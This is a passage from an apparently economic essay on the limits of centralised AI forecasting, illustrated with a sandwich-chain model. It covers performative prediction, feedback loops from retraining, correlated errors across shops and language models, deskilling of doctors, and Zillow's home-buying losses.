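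Retraining the model on the new behaviour may not solve the problem, because the new model will change behaviour again. Juan Perdomo and colleagues analysed this loop in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes what it predicts.

For example, suppose that commuters are more likely to come to a shop whose shelves look full. If the shop puts out *f* sandwiches a day, the number that people want is

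60 + *b*(*f* − 60),

where *b* is the number of extra customers that each extra sandwich attracts. At the end of each month, head office measures how many sandwiches people wanted, including those who found the shelf empty, and retrains the model, which then orders that number. An order of 60 produces a demand for 60, so the model has no reason to change it. The table shows what happens if the shop starts at 50.

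| Daily order | If *b* is 0.8 | If *b* is 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 50 |
| After one retraining | 52 | 48 |
| After two | 53.6 | 45.6 |
| After five | 56.7 | 35.1 |
| After ten | 58.9 | 0 |

When *b* is 0.8, each retraining removes a fifth of the remaining distance and the order settles at 60. When *b* is 1.2, every cut in the order drives away more customers than the number of sandwiches it saves, so the next forecast is lower still and the shop ends up selling none. Retraining settles in this example if *b* is between −1 and 1. Perdomo and colleagues prove a more general condition, which is that

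ε < γ/β.

Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ how sharply the training error curves upwards around its lowest point, and β how quickly the slope of that error can change. Roughly, retraining settles if people don't react too strongly to the model.

Orders can settle at 60 even when a larger order would make more money. Suppose that *b* is 0.8, the shelf holds 100 sandwiches, and the manager has always filled it. She sells 92 a day and throws eight away. Each sandwich costs £2 and sells for £3, so she makes £76 a day. Software trained on her records orders 92, then about 86, then about 80, and gradually falls towards 60. Waste falls every month and the forecasts become more accurate, but the daily profit falls to £60, because the over-ordering that looked like a bias had been bringing in customers.

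Perdomo and colleagues distinguish a stable model, which is the best one for the data its own use produces, from an optimal model, which gives the best result once its effect on the data is counted. In the example, the stable order is 60 and the optimal order is 100. Retraining more often only gets the shop to 60 sooner. To find out about the missing £16, the chain would have to deliberately fill the shelves in some shops and watch what happened over several weeks.

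Financial markets offer a more realistic case, because traders' forecasts move prices and the prices then become data for the next forecasts. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) models investors who each have public records and a private clue, such as strong orders noticed on a visit to a supplier. If better AI can already infer the supplier's sales from published reports, the clue changes an investor's forecast less, so he trades on it less and the price reflects less of it. In one calculation, a measure of how clearly prices reveal these private clues fell from 2.47 to 2.26 when some investors adopted advanced AI, then to 2.07 after everyone retrained on the new prices. Much of the second fall came from investors who had not bought the better AI.

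Shimao also trained neural networks to trade with one another, and retrained them repeatedly. Several of the networks' settings stabilised when each round reused the same random market disturbances, but kept drifting when each round used fresh data. Real markets always supply fresh data, so a model retrained on it may never reach a stable point.

Investors with simple tools learned about 36 per cent more from the prices in these simulations, because the prices now reflected analysis that those investors couldn't do themselves. But this gain matters less for Hayek's argument than the loss. A small manufacturer would learn more about published statistics from a tin price set this way, and less about what the manager of a distant mine had noticed that morning.

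### When people stop finding things out

Investors who rely on public data may eventually stop visiting suppliers, just as a shop manager may stop asking customers about their plans once she no longer places the orders. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that centralisation can weaken people's incentives to invest in their own skills and knowledge. But their café model has only one round of effort and production, so it leaves out how headquarters' knowledge goes out of date in a real neighbourhood as schools change their timetables and customers move away.

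Suppose a model starts with 90 per cent of the relevant local information, and a fifth of what it has becomes out of date each year. If nobody replaces the outdated information, the model has about 46 per cent after three years. The chain might not notice, because it no longer has a manager's orders to compare with the software's. The manager also learned some things only by trying them, such as putting out soup on a cold day, and that learning stops when she no longer makes the decisions.

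Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar study this problem for society as a whole in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026). In their model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, which everybody shares, and knowledge of one's own situation. When people make an effort to learn about their own situation, they also add a little to general knowledge. For instance, a nurse who works out why one patient is reacting badly to a drug may learn something that helps other nurses. Her own patient benefits, but she has no reason to take the benefit to other nurses into account.

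When AI gives good advice about each person's situation, people have less reason to put effort into learning for themselves. Their decisions improve at first, but they add less to the general knowledge that everyone shares. If the advice is accurate enough and people cut their effort sharply in response, that knowledge eventually disappears. More accurate AI can therefore leave people worse off in the long run, and a moderate level of accuracy may be best.

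This possibility is theoretical and depends on people being the source of general knowledge. If AI systems ran their own experiments, or sensors recorded the drug reactions, the stock of general knowledge could keep growing while people learned less. That is more plausible in mathematics than for the care home's bread order.

More direct evidence that people lose skills comes from a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues. It looked at doctors in four Polish centres who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. Before they had the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without AI. The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload may explain some of the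 fall. But it suggests that even experienced doctors may be a weaker backup for the software than their past record implies.

*Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?* (Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues, 2026) warns of "uninvention", in which a company automates a process and loses the human knowledge behind it. It too recommends leaving people some of the tasks that software could do, both to keep them in practice and to record what they know, but it offers no data on whether this works. If the software makes £5 a day more than a manager would, letting her make the decisions one day in ten costs an average of 50 pence a day per shop, or £73,000 a year for four hundred shops. For that money, the chain would have four hundred people who could take over from the software, and a regular comparison between them and the software.

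### The same mistake in every shop

If the chain relies on one model, a change in conditions can also cause the same error everywhere at once. Suppose that *N* shops each place orders with a typical error (standard deviation) of σ sandwiches, and that ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two shops. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the chain's total error is

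*N*σ² × [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ].

If the shops' errors are unrelated, some shops order too many while others order too few, so most of the error cancels. Even a modest correlation between the errors prevents this.

| Who orders for the 400 shops | Typical error in one shop | Correlation | Typical error for the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers with unrelated errors | 10 | 0 | 200 |
| Managers with some shared errors | 10 | 0.25 | 2,007 |
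| One model after a change that affects every shop | 5 | 1 | 2,000 |

The model is twice as accurate as a manager in every shop, but its total error across the chain is ten times that of four hundred independent managers. For waste and empty shelves, the chain should care about the error in each shop, where the model is better, because surplus sandwiches in one town can't make up for a shortage in another. The total error matters to the bakery that supplies all the shops, and to anyone who could go bankrupt on a single bad day.

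Whether pricing errors were related mattered to Zillow, which had borrowed heavily to buy its houses. If its estimates for the 15,436 houses it sold in 2021 had typically been wrong by 10 per cent, but the errors had been unrelated, the average error would have been only about 0.08 per cent, and Zillow could easily have kept within 2 per cent of break-even. But an error in a forecast for the whole market affects every house at once, and buying more houses doesn't reduce it.

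People's errors are correlated too. Thousands of house buyers can believe in the same boom, and shop managers may all dread complaints. In the table, managers whose errors have a correlation of only 0.25 do slightly worse in total than the model. The case for having many decision-makers therefore depends on how differently they think as well as how many there are.

Using models from several companies may restore only some of that variety, because the models often make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would agree only a third of the time. The errors of more accurate models were more closely correlated,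 even when the models had different designs and came from different companies. As models improve, they may therefore make fewer mistakes but share more of those that remain. If one bank turns down a sound borrower because of a shared mistake, other banks are more likely to turn her down too, even if they use different models.

### Can retraining keep up?

Engineers can address much of this by retraining models faster than people change their habits. Some systems already learn almost continuously. In September 2025 the company behind the coding tool Cursor said it was releasing new versions of its code-completion model several times a day, each trained on whether programmers had accepted the previous version's suggestions. One resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate.

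A shop's software can learn about a change faster when the change is larger or affects more shops. In the trial of the sandwich display, each shop's sales varied randomly by about fifteen a day. With that variation, a drop of 50 is obvious after one day, but a drop of five in a single shop takes about 36 days to stand out, because only then is it twice the typical random error in the average. Pooling data helps here, as it did in the trial. If all four hundred shops lose five sandwiches a day, and their random variation is unrelated, head office can see the drop the next morning, when no shop manager could tell it from an ordinary slow day.

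Central software therefore has a clear advantage when a small change affects many places and the results come in quickly. The manager does better when a change affects only her shop and she hears about it in advance, as she might have heard about the insurer's plans. She may also know how long the change will last.

Retraining helps much less when results come in slowly. Cursor's users accept or reject a suggestion within seconds, but a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower will repay. Buchak and colleagues found that iBuyers resold about half of their houses within three months and about three-quarters within six. An iBuyer can spot a fall in the market sooner by watching other people's sales, but those sales won't show that its own sellers are hiding damp cellars, because the other houses weren't selected in the same way.

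A company may also have committed itself by the time the evidence arrives. Zillow expected most of its additional losses in the last quarter of 2021 to come from houses it had agreed to buy but did not yet own. A perfectly retrained model would have recognised that those prices were too high, but Zillow would still have had to pay them. Barton said that the company could have adjusted its models and carried on, but that it would be naive to expect no more surprises. Buying fewer houses before it knew the results of its earlier purchases would have limited the loss.
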